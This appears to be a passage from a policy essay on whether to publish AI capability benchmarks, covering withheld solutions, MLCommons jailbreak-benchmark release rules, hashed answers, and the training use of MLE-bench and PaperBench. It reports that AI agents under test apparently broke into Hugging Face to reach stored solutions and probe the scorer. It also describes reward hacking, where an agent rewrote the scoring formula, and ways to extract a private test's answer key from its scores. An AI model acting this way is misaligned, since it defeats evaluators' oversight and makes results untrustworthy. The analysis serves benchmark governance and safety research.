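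Another biology benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), withholds much more. Its 322 questions ask how to solve practical problems in virology experiments, which people usually learn by working in a laboratory. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The builders published these results but shared the full question set only with selected AI developers. Secrecy makes more sense here than for a collection of old software flaws, which maintainers can patch before the benchmark comes out. There is no equivalent fix for a virus once a useful answer about it becomes public.

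### Choosing which solutions to withhold

Software security provides some direct evidence about how much an attacker would gain from a published solution. Saebo and colleagues had three experts rate proofs of concept (small demonstrations that a flaw exists) on a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 means the demonstration shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw and 4 means it achieves or nearly achieves the attacker's aim.

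They then asked two open-weight models to turn known flaws into working attacks, with and without a proof of concept to start from. Adding the two models' results together gives:

| Rating of the proof of concept | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 25 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Level 4 | 36 of 54 | 52 of 54 |

The models also used far fewer tokens at these levels when they had the demonstration. The researchers found that the demonstrations became much more useful between levels 2 and 3. A publisher could therefore release the solutions at levels 1 and 2, so that others can check that the tasks work, and keep the higher levels for vetted users.

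Withholding the level 3 and 4 demonstrations would only partly succeed, mostly by making attacks take more work, since the models managed about 60% of the attacks at those levels with no help. Deciding which demonstrations to withhold is also difficult. Two experts gave the same rating in only 52.5% of comparisons, and in almost 18% they placed a demonstration on opposite sides of the line between levels 2 and 3. A single reviewer would probably release some demonstrations that a second reviewer would have withheld.

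### The release rules of MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI tests, has written unusually detailed rules for a partial release. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. They then sent rewritten versions that used known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team published some of the material behind these figures and withheld the rest:

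| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and how the categories work | The prompts, templates and code, and which techniques the test includes |
| Scorer | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | Its component models, their instructions and the exact thresholds |
| Results | Overall grades for each system, and results for each hazard across all systems | Each system's results for a particular hazard or type of attack |

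The team treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. For each hazard, they considered factors including whether the content has a lawful use and whether attackers lack the information or only the materials. They expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for weapons capable of mass harm.

The team reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation, although that content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual systems would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so the team expects to publish those results later. Test content can be far too dangerous to release even when the scores are useful and fairly safe to publish.

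A member organisation suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and the team adopted the condition. The benchmark can't meet it yet. With 24 requests for a hazard and an unsafe rate of about 19%, the standard error for one system is about 8 percentage points. Testing eleven rewritten versions of each request would reduce the error to about 2.4 points if the answers were completely independent. But versions of the same request have a lot in common, so the true figure would be between the two. Neither figure includes scoring mistakes.

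Outside checking is the arrangement's weak point. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but the paper mentions only one review of the attack code so far, by a member organisation. More scrutiny would help explain why three systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The published totals don't show whether the systems were robust, they failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the scorer misjudged their answers.

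The techniques all came from papers, practitioners and community submissions, so withholding them keeps little from a determined attacker. It does more to stop developers from training a model to recognise the specific attacks in the test. MLCommons similarly protects its related safety benchmark, AILuminate, by dividing more than 24,000 prompts in each language into a public practice set and a private official set. If a system does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones, its developer has probably trained on them.

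### Hashed answers

A builder can also publish the questions with the answers scrambled by a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that no one can practically turn back into the text. Websites store passwords this way so they can check a password without keeping a readable copy.

The 2023 hashmarks proposal would publish the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge but only hashes of the answers. Experts write questions and hash each answer together with its question, so that nobody can prepare one list of hashes for every question. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers the same way. An auditor keeps the questions on which the hashes agree, without reading the answers, and publishes them with the hashes. A developer can then hash a model's answer and check it against the published hash.

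Changing one letter of an answer changes its whole hash, so the method only works for answers with one standard form, such as the name of a chemical. A good explanation in slightly different words would be marked wrong.

Its main weakness is guessing. An attacker can hash one candidate after another until something matches. If there are $N$ plausible answers, each hash takes time $t$, and the attacker has $c$ processor cores, the search takes on average about

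$$\frac{N\,t}{2c}$$

The proposal uses a deliberately slow function that takes about a minute per hash on one core. Finding the answer in a list of 10,000 chemicals would take about three and a half days on average with one core, but five minutes with a thousand. A yes-or-no question would take two minutes at most. An attacker can also ask a language model to rank the candidates, and if the right answer is in the top 20, a single core finds it within 20 minutes.

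Slow hashing also makes training harder, though perhaps not by enough. A training step like Xiaomi's, with about 25,000 attempts, would need around 17 days of checking on one core, or 25 minutes on a thousand cores. This would stop a student with a laptop, but a large developer could tolerate the delay. The model also gets no partial credit for a nearly correct answer, which makes learning less efficient.

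The questions remain readable, so they can still draw attention to dangerous topics. A benchmark builder could hide the important ones among harmless decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concern real dangers, a model could score 90% and miss all of them. A developer who runs the test privately can also lie about the result.

Hashing the flag in a hacking contest task hides the part that is least useful to an attacker. Flags suit hashing because a long random string is unambiguous and almost impossible to guess. But a model learns from the vulnerable server and the experience of breaking into it, and hashing the flag doesn't protect either.

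Hashes may be more useful for building trust in a fully private test. The builder can publish one hash of the whole test file before testing any system. An auditor who later receives the file can confirm that the builder didn't change the questions after seeing the scores.

### How private tests fail

The scores on a private test can reveal its answers. Suppose a developer can submit answers to a hidden four-choice test as often as it likes and sees the exact total each time. It can change one answer and see whether the total rises, falls or stays the same. Finding the right answer to a question this way takes at most two changes, and one and a half on average. For 500 questions, the developer would need about 750 submissions to recover the entire key, without understanding any of the questions.

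Hosts can limit the number of submissions or round the scores, so that contestants can't easily infer the hidden answers from their results. The competition site Kaggle gives contestants feedback on one part of the hidden data and bases the final ranking on another. This kind of leak mostly makes scores less reliable and spreads very little capability, because people can't learn much about a subject from a list of correct multiple-choice letters.

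Access to a private benchmark can also be unequal from the start. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions, while most other developers could not. OpenAI agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had no good way to verify this. Even without training on the problems, a developer can benefit from knowing what kind a test contains. The sensible safeguard is a further set of problems that the sponsor can't see either, because a large difference between scores on the two sets would be a warning sign.

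Keeping FrontierMath's problems secret also meant that fewer people could find mistakes in them. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Publication alone might not have prevented these errors, since many of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were faulty too.

Even secure storage may not be enough to protect withheld solutions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and reached stored solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

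A benchmark developer who withholds solutions now has to protect them from the AI systems being tested as well as from people. The safest course is to store the solutions where those systems can't reach them, and to retain working attacks only if the scorer needs them.

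## Weighing faster progress against better knowledge

A benchmark can speed up dangerous research and still be worth publishing if people learn enough from it. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that information about what AI systems can do generally meets this condition. At the time, he headed the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team (now the separate organisation METR) was deciding how much to reveal about its work on AI agents. He wanted the team to share more, including tasks, results, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results.

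### Who learns from a published result

People who work with language models every day have a good sense of what the models can do, while most officials and members of the public don't. Christiano concludes that outsiders learn more from a published result than the people advancing AI do.

He expects this knowledge to reduce risk in several ways. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities once they believe those capabilities are real. Companies decide how carefully to guard a model by estimating how much harm someone could do with a stolen copy. Even a cautious company can make mistakes if it wrongly assumes, for example, that its model can't tell a test from real use.

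Christiano accepts that the same information can speed up AI. Investors who had underestimated the technology may put in more money, and researchers who see a weakness may fix it. He thinks both effects are small, because progress also depends on computer chips, trained engineers, paying customers and much else. The biggest enthusiasts already spend so much that extra enthusiasm adds little. Different people also tend to come up with the same useful ideas at about the same time. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, several people had independently thought of having it write out its reasoning step by step.

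His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He also thinks better understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. If it cut the risk by 30%, acceleration at that ratio would add back 3% to 6% of the original risk.

No measurement supports either number, and Christiano was not a neutral judge, since he had encouraged the team to test agents. He replies that he encouraged the work because he already believed in its benefits. The ratio is also incomplete for a dual-use benchmark. Christiano was mostly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, so he didn't count the harm from a criminal copying a released attack.

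### What a day is worth

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for powerful AI, but Christiano argues that it also slows later progress, which makes up for some of the lost time. If researchers make the easy improvements now, nobody can make them later when more money is available. He also thinks that later time is more valuable, because researchers will be able to study systems closer to the ones they worry about and governments will be paying more attention.

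Suppose that a release brings progress forward by one day, that $c$ days come back later, and that each of those is worth $w$ of today's days. The net change in preparation time, measured in today's days, is

$$cw - 1$$

For AI agents, Christiano guesses that half of each day lost to acceleration is regained later ($c = 0.5$) and that a later day is worth twice as much ($w = 2$), which makes the net effect zero. But he considers any $c$ from 0 to 0.9 plausible. With $w$ still at 2, the world loses the whole day at $c = 0$ and gains 0.8 of a day at $c = 0.9$, so his estimates don't settle whether speeding up agents is good or bad.

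A higher $w$ would strengthen his argument. He thinks a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expects the value to double several more times. If a later day is worth four of today's, the release breaks even when it regains only a quarter of a day later for each day lost now.

A footnote in the same essay makes the argument harder to apply today. If every part of AI moved forward by one day, powerful systems would arrive exactly one day sooner and none of that time would be recovered later. The average of $c$ over all forms of progress is therefore zero. Christiano expects $c$ to be above zero in neglected areas, which can easily expand later, and below zero in areas that already get heavy investment. His half-day estimate relied on agents being neglected, and he described companies spending billions on larger models but only millions on agents.

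Agents are no longer neglected. The large developers sell coding agents and train their models to work as agents, and Xiaomi alone spent millions of dollars on such training. By Christiano's reasoning, $c$ for agents should have fallen, perhaps to zero or below. If $c$ is negative, placing a higher value on later time makes acceleration more harmful. With $c = -0.25$, each day of acceleration is as bad as losing 1.5 of today's days when $w = 2$ and 2 days when $w = 4$.

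Heavy investment also has an effect in the other direction, because one more benchmark makes less difference to a crowded field. If a release brings progress forward by $a$ days, its total cost in time is

$$a(1-cw)$$

Since 2023, $1-cw$ has probably risen and $a$ has probably fallen, so the total could have moved either way.

The guess of 5 to 10 is also sensitive to $c$. Christiano made it for information about AI in general, where less time presumably comes back than for agents. Suppose he had $c = 0.25$ and $w = 2$ in mind, so that each day of acceleration lost half a day. If $c$ then fell to zero, the loss would double and the ratio would drop to between 2.5 and 5. If he instead had $c = 0.4$ in mind, the same fall to zero would multiply the loss by five and leave a ratio of only 1 to 2. The benefits of sharing would still exceed the losses in the first case, but only barely, if at all,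 in the second.

Christiano's other reason not to worry much about better agents was that people can read and check the steps an agent takes. He thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. This part of the essay holds up poorly now that developers train agents by rewarding final results and Xiaomi has had to build several defences against reward hacking. Christiano had said that his argument was at best marginally relevant to systems optimised end to end, which is how developers optimise agents when they use a benchmark as a training environment.

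### Objections from people who share the worry

Other people who worry about advanced AI think capability tests do more harm than good by default. One reason is that a score meant to alarm sceptical officials, by showing that agents can do an engineer's job, can also persuade sceptical investors to fund AI companies. A public ranking also gives those companies a target to compete for.

The most useful objection is that a developer who has a test can learn something new from it after every change to the model, whereas a published result gives them only one piece of information. On this view, a capability test is probably harmful unless its builder keeps it from developers. The objection applies mainly to Christiano's proposal to share the tasks as well as the results. It is compatible with much of his case, because outsiders can learn from results without seeing the tasks.

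Even careful testing can improve the systems being tested, because finding out what a model can do often means building a better agent around it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of replicating AI research, also reports results for a version of its agent that couldn't stop early and was told to work in small steps. With this version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, but the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, so the paper also shows readers how to get more work out of o1.

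Critics also doubt that warnings change much. They think politicians respond to what AI visibly does in the world, and that companies release models despite worrying results. The record is mixed. Anthropic held back Mythos, but AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra led to no visible change. Christiano's ratio depends partly on how often people act on warnings. If they do so only a tenth as often as he assumed, and the benefits shrink in proportion, the benefits no longer exceed the harms even at the top of his range.

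One survey gives some evidence of how common these objections were. In November 2023, Cotra (2023) announced that Open Philanthropy would fund benchmarks for AI agents and research on the effects of language models. She had first asked 47 senior people working on risks from AI whether this would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn.

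The critics were a minority of the people Cotra surveyed, which is weak evidence that they were wrong. She chose the respondents and knew who they were, and some may have hoped for grants from her employer. The survey also came before the experiments with CTF-Dojo, CyberGym and similar material showed how easily a public test can become a training environment.

### Developers who already have private tests

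A common reply to the critics is that large developers already have plenty of private tests, so a public one helps outsiders catch up without giving the developers much new information. OpenAI's handling of PaperBench gives this some support, since the company published the benchmark but kept further tasks for internal use. A company like this probably learns little from someone else's version of a test it already runs.

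The reply leaves out universities and small firms, which can't easily build their own tests, and criminals, who may want the attacks more than the scores. Investors and customers don't see private results, so a public ranking can still increase the pressure on companies that already have good internal tests.

Large companies also use public benchmarks. Researchers at Meta used MLE-bench, a public benchmark from OpenAI, as the starting point for a training set. Meta could surely have collected similar tasks itself, but using the benchmark saved it that work.

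### When the test measures AI research

Tests of AI research ability are the hardest case to weigh, because the skill they measure can speed up AI development. A release that advances agents' hacking skills by a week may bring attacks a week sooner, but one that makes AI research as a whole 1% faster would put every capability about a week ahead of schedule after two years, and the lead would keep growing. A single benchmark probably speeds up research by much less than 1%, but even a small speedup accumulates over time.

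These tests can also provide unusually important knowledge. To prepare for much faster AI progress, a government needs to know when agents can do the work of AI researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that cover this ability.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent gets a description and a dataset, has up to 24 hours to train a model, and submits its predictions. A grading program compares the result with the original entrants' scores and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the agent did well enough. The best agent at the time won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions, or 34.1% with eight attempts at each.

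OpenAI released the agents it had tested, the graders and the code that assembles the datasets, according to *mle bench*, a copy of the project's public page. By October 2025 the top entry listed there had won medals in 43.56% of the competitions. The team behind it had released its grading reports but, unlike OpenAI, had not released its agent's source code.

Chan and colleagues warned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance AI faster than people can understand the consequences. They still published their benchmark, to support research on agents and to "increase transparency into acceleration risks at research labs". An open benchmark can provide only part of that transparency, because outsiders still can't test unreleased models.

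PaperBench is closer to real research. It asks an agent to replicate 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch, without looking at the original code. A language model checks the replications against 8,316 requirements, which Starace and colleagues wrote with the papers' authors over several weeks per paper. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

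Starace and colleagues also warned in their impact statement that models able to replicate and then improve on the latest methods could speed up development until companies had too little time to assess risks. They published the benchmark to give people a way to measure this ability. They also released a small practice set of two papers and a cheaper version of the benchmark that checks only the code.

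RE-Bench, another test of this kind, consists of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering. Starace and colleagues note that most of them give the agent an exact score for its performance. This makes progress easy to see and would also make the problems convenient for training, although seven is very few.

### Signs of use in training

The clearest evidence of training on a benchmark involves MLE-bench. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to solve 12 of its competitions. The model wrote a program, the software ran it, and the benchmark's grader supplied the reward. The researchers gave partial credit to programs that failed after completing some steps, such as loading the data. Training took one to three days per competition on eight graphics processors, which many university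 groups could afford.

On average, the small model then did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received no extra training. The comparison favors the small model because the researchers trained and tested it on the same competitions and reported the best of 128 programs according to the grader. The experiment shows that the grader works well as a source of rewards, but not that the model became better at engineering in general.

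It also produced an example of reward hacking. The task in one competition is to find the phrase that best expresses the mood of a tweet. In an early version of the training, the agent wrote its own copy of the scoring formula and used it to search the test input for a good phrase, instead of using machine learning.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta researchers used language models to turn 60 MLE-bench competitions into 848 new training tasks, about 14 for every original. Each new task kept the underlying structure of a competition but moved it to another field, so a task about classifying pictures of animals might become one about damaged roads. Each had only 50 to 200 training examples, which cut the average running time of an agent's program from 196 seconds to 14.

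They then tested three models on 22 easier MLE-bench competitions that they had kept out of training:

| Model size | Medals before training | Medals after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| 30 billion parameters | 3 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

Zhou and colleagues report gains of 25% to 101%, which amount to one to three extra medals per model. Luck could easily explain any one of these gains, though all three models improved. On another set of 62 competitions, the largest model's score relative to human entrants rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one kind of agent software. The mid-sized model's score, with a different kind, barely changed, from 37.7 to 37.9.

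A few dozen good tasks can serve as models for hundreds more, so the number of tasks in a release is a poor guide to its value for training. A publisher who releases a small sample and withholds the rest gets less protection than one would expect from the sample's size.

The evidence that developers train on PaperBench is weaker. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of how developers train agents, lists PaperBench and MLE-bench among available environments. This shows that researchers see PaperBench as potential training material, but not that anyone has trained on it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) is about training for the skill PaperBench tests, which a developer could do with papers outside the benchmark.

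PaperBench would also be expensive to train on. At the prices Starace and colleagues paid in 2025, even one round of practice, with 16 attempts at each of the 20 papers, would cost about $128,000 to run with o1 and $21,000 to grade. A developer training its own model would pay for computing instead of o1's commercial price, and the code-only version would cut grading to about $3,200. But the language model that does the grading makes mistakes, and training on its grades could teach an agent to exploit those mistakes.

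Withholding MLE-bench would probably not have prevented this kind of training. The competitions were already on Kaggle, and *FML-bench* (2025) describes several similar tests, including MLAgentBench from 2023 and DSBench, which also uses Kaggle competitions. OpenAI added careful selection, new test data and graders that anyone can run. Developers can now generate practice tasks automatically, as *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) does for research agents.

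Such training may also improve a narrower skill than AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle competitions have clear goals and clean data, while a real researcher often has to work out what the problem is. Training on these competitions probably speeds up AI progress less than the name "machine learning engineering" suggests, but for the same reason a high score is weaker evidence that AI research is about to be automated.

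PaperBench's mix of public and private tasks is a reasonable compromise for this kind of test, but OpenAI is the wrong organisation to be the only holder of the private tasks. An outside host could use them to compare companies, and OpenAI would lose a source of feedback its competitors lack.

### Four questions about a single release

The decision whether to release a particular benchmark depends on the value of the knowledge ($K$), the cost of acceleration and the harm from spreading the capability ($H$). With all three measured in today's days of preparation, a release is worthwhile if

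$$K > a(1-cw) + H$$

Nobody can put reliable numbers into this, but the answers to four questions show which part is likely to be largest.

**What does the benchmark add to existing tests?** Everything in the formula depends on the difference the release makes. If similar tests are already public, the new one may add little danger but also little knowledge. A good answer names something people could learn from the new benchmark but not from the old ones. PaperBench meets this standard because its detailed requirements took experts weeks to write and cover whole research projects. A benchmark far ahead of any substitute, as TREC may have been, can do more good and more harm than a slightly better version of Cybench.

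The people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" probably gain the most, but their intentions also matter. A university group that trains a small model on MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions becomes somewhat better at ordinary data analysis. A criminal group that gets a working exploit can use it on anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The risk from MLE-bench therefore comes mostly from faster progress ($a$), while the risk from a set of exploits comes mostly from spread ($H$).

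How easily developers can train on a benchmark depends mainly on whether scoring is automatic, how much each attempt costs, and whether current models sometimes succeed. MLE-bench does well on all three, at least once a developer has made the datasets smaller. PaperBench is much harder to train on. If a benchmark would make a good training environment, the builder can publish the design and results and have a neutral host run the tests. This matters most for tests of research ability, where faster training could affect every other capability.

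**Can defenders act on the result?** Maintainers can patch a software flaw that an agent finds, while a company whose model gets a worrying virology score has to add safeguards to the model. For tests of AI research, mostly governments and AI developers would have to act, and they need to know which score calls for action. Chan and colleagues think a model that can solve "a large fraction" of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. They don't say how large that fraction has to be or what anyone should do when a model reaches it.

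Before releasing a benchmark, its builder can ask a few officials and company safety teams what result would change their plans. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so a vague answer doesn't prove that they would ignore a warning. But if none of them can name such a result, the builder shouldn't count early warning as a major benefit of publishing the tasks.
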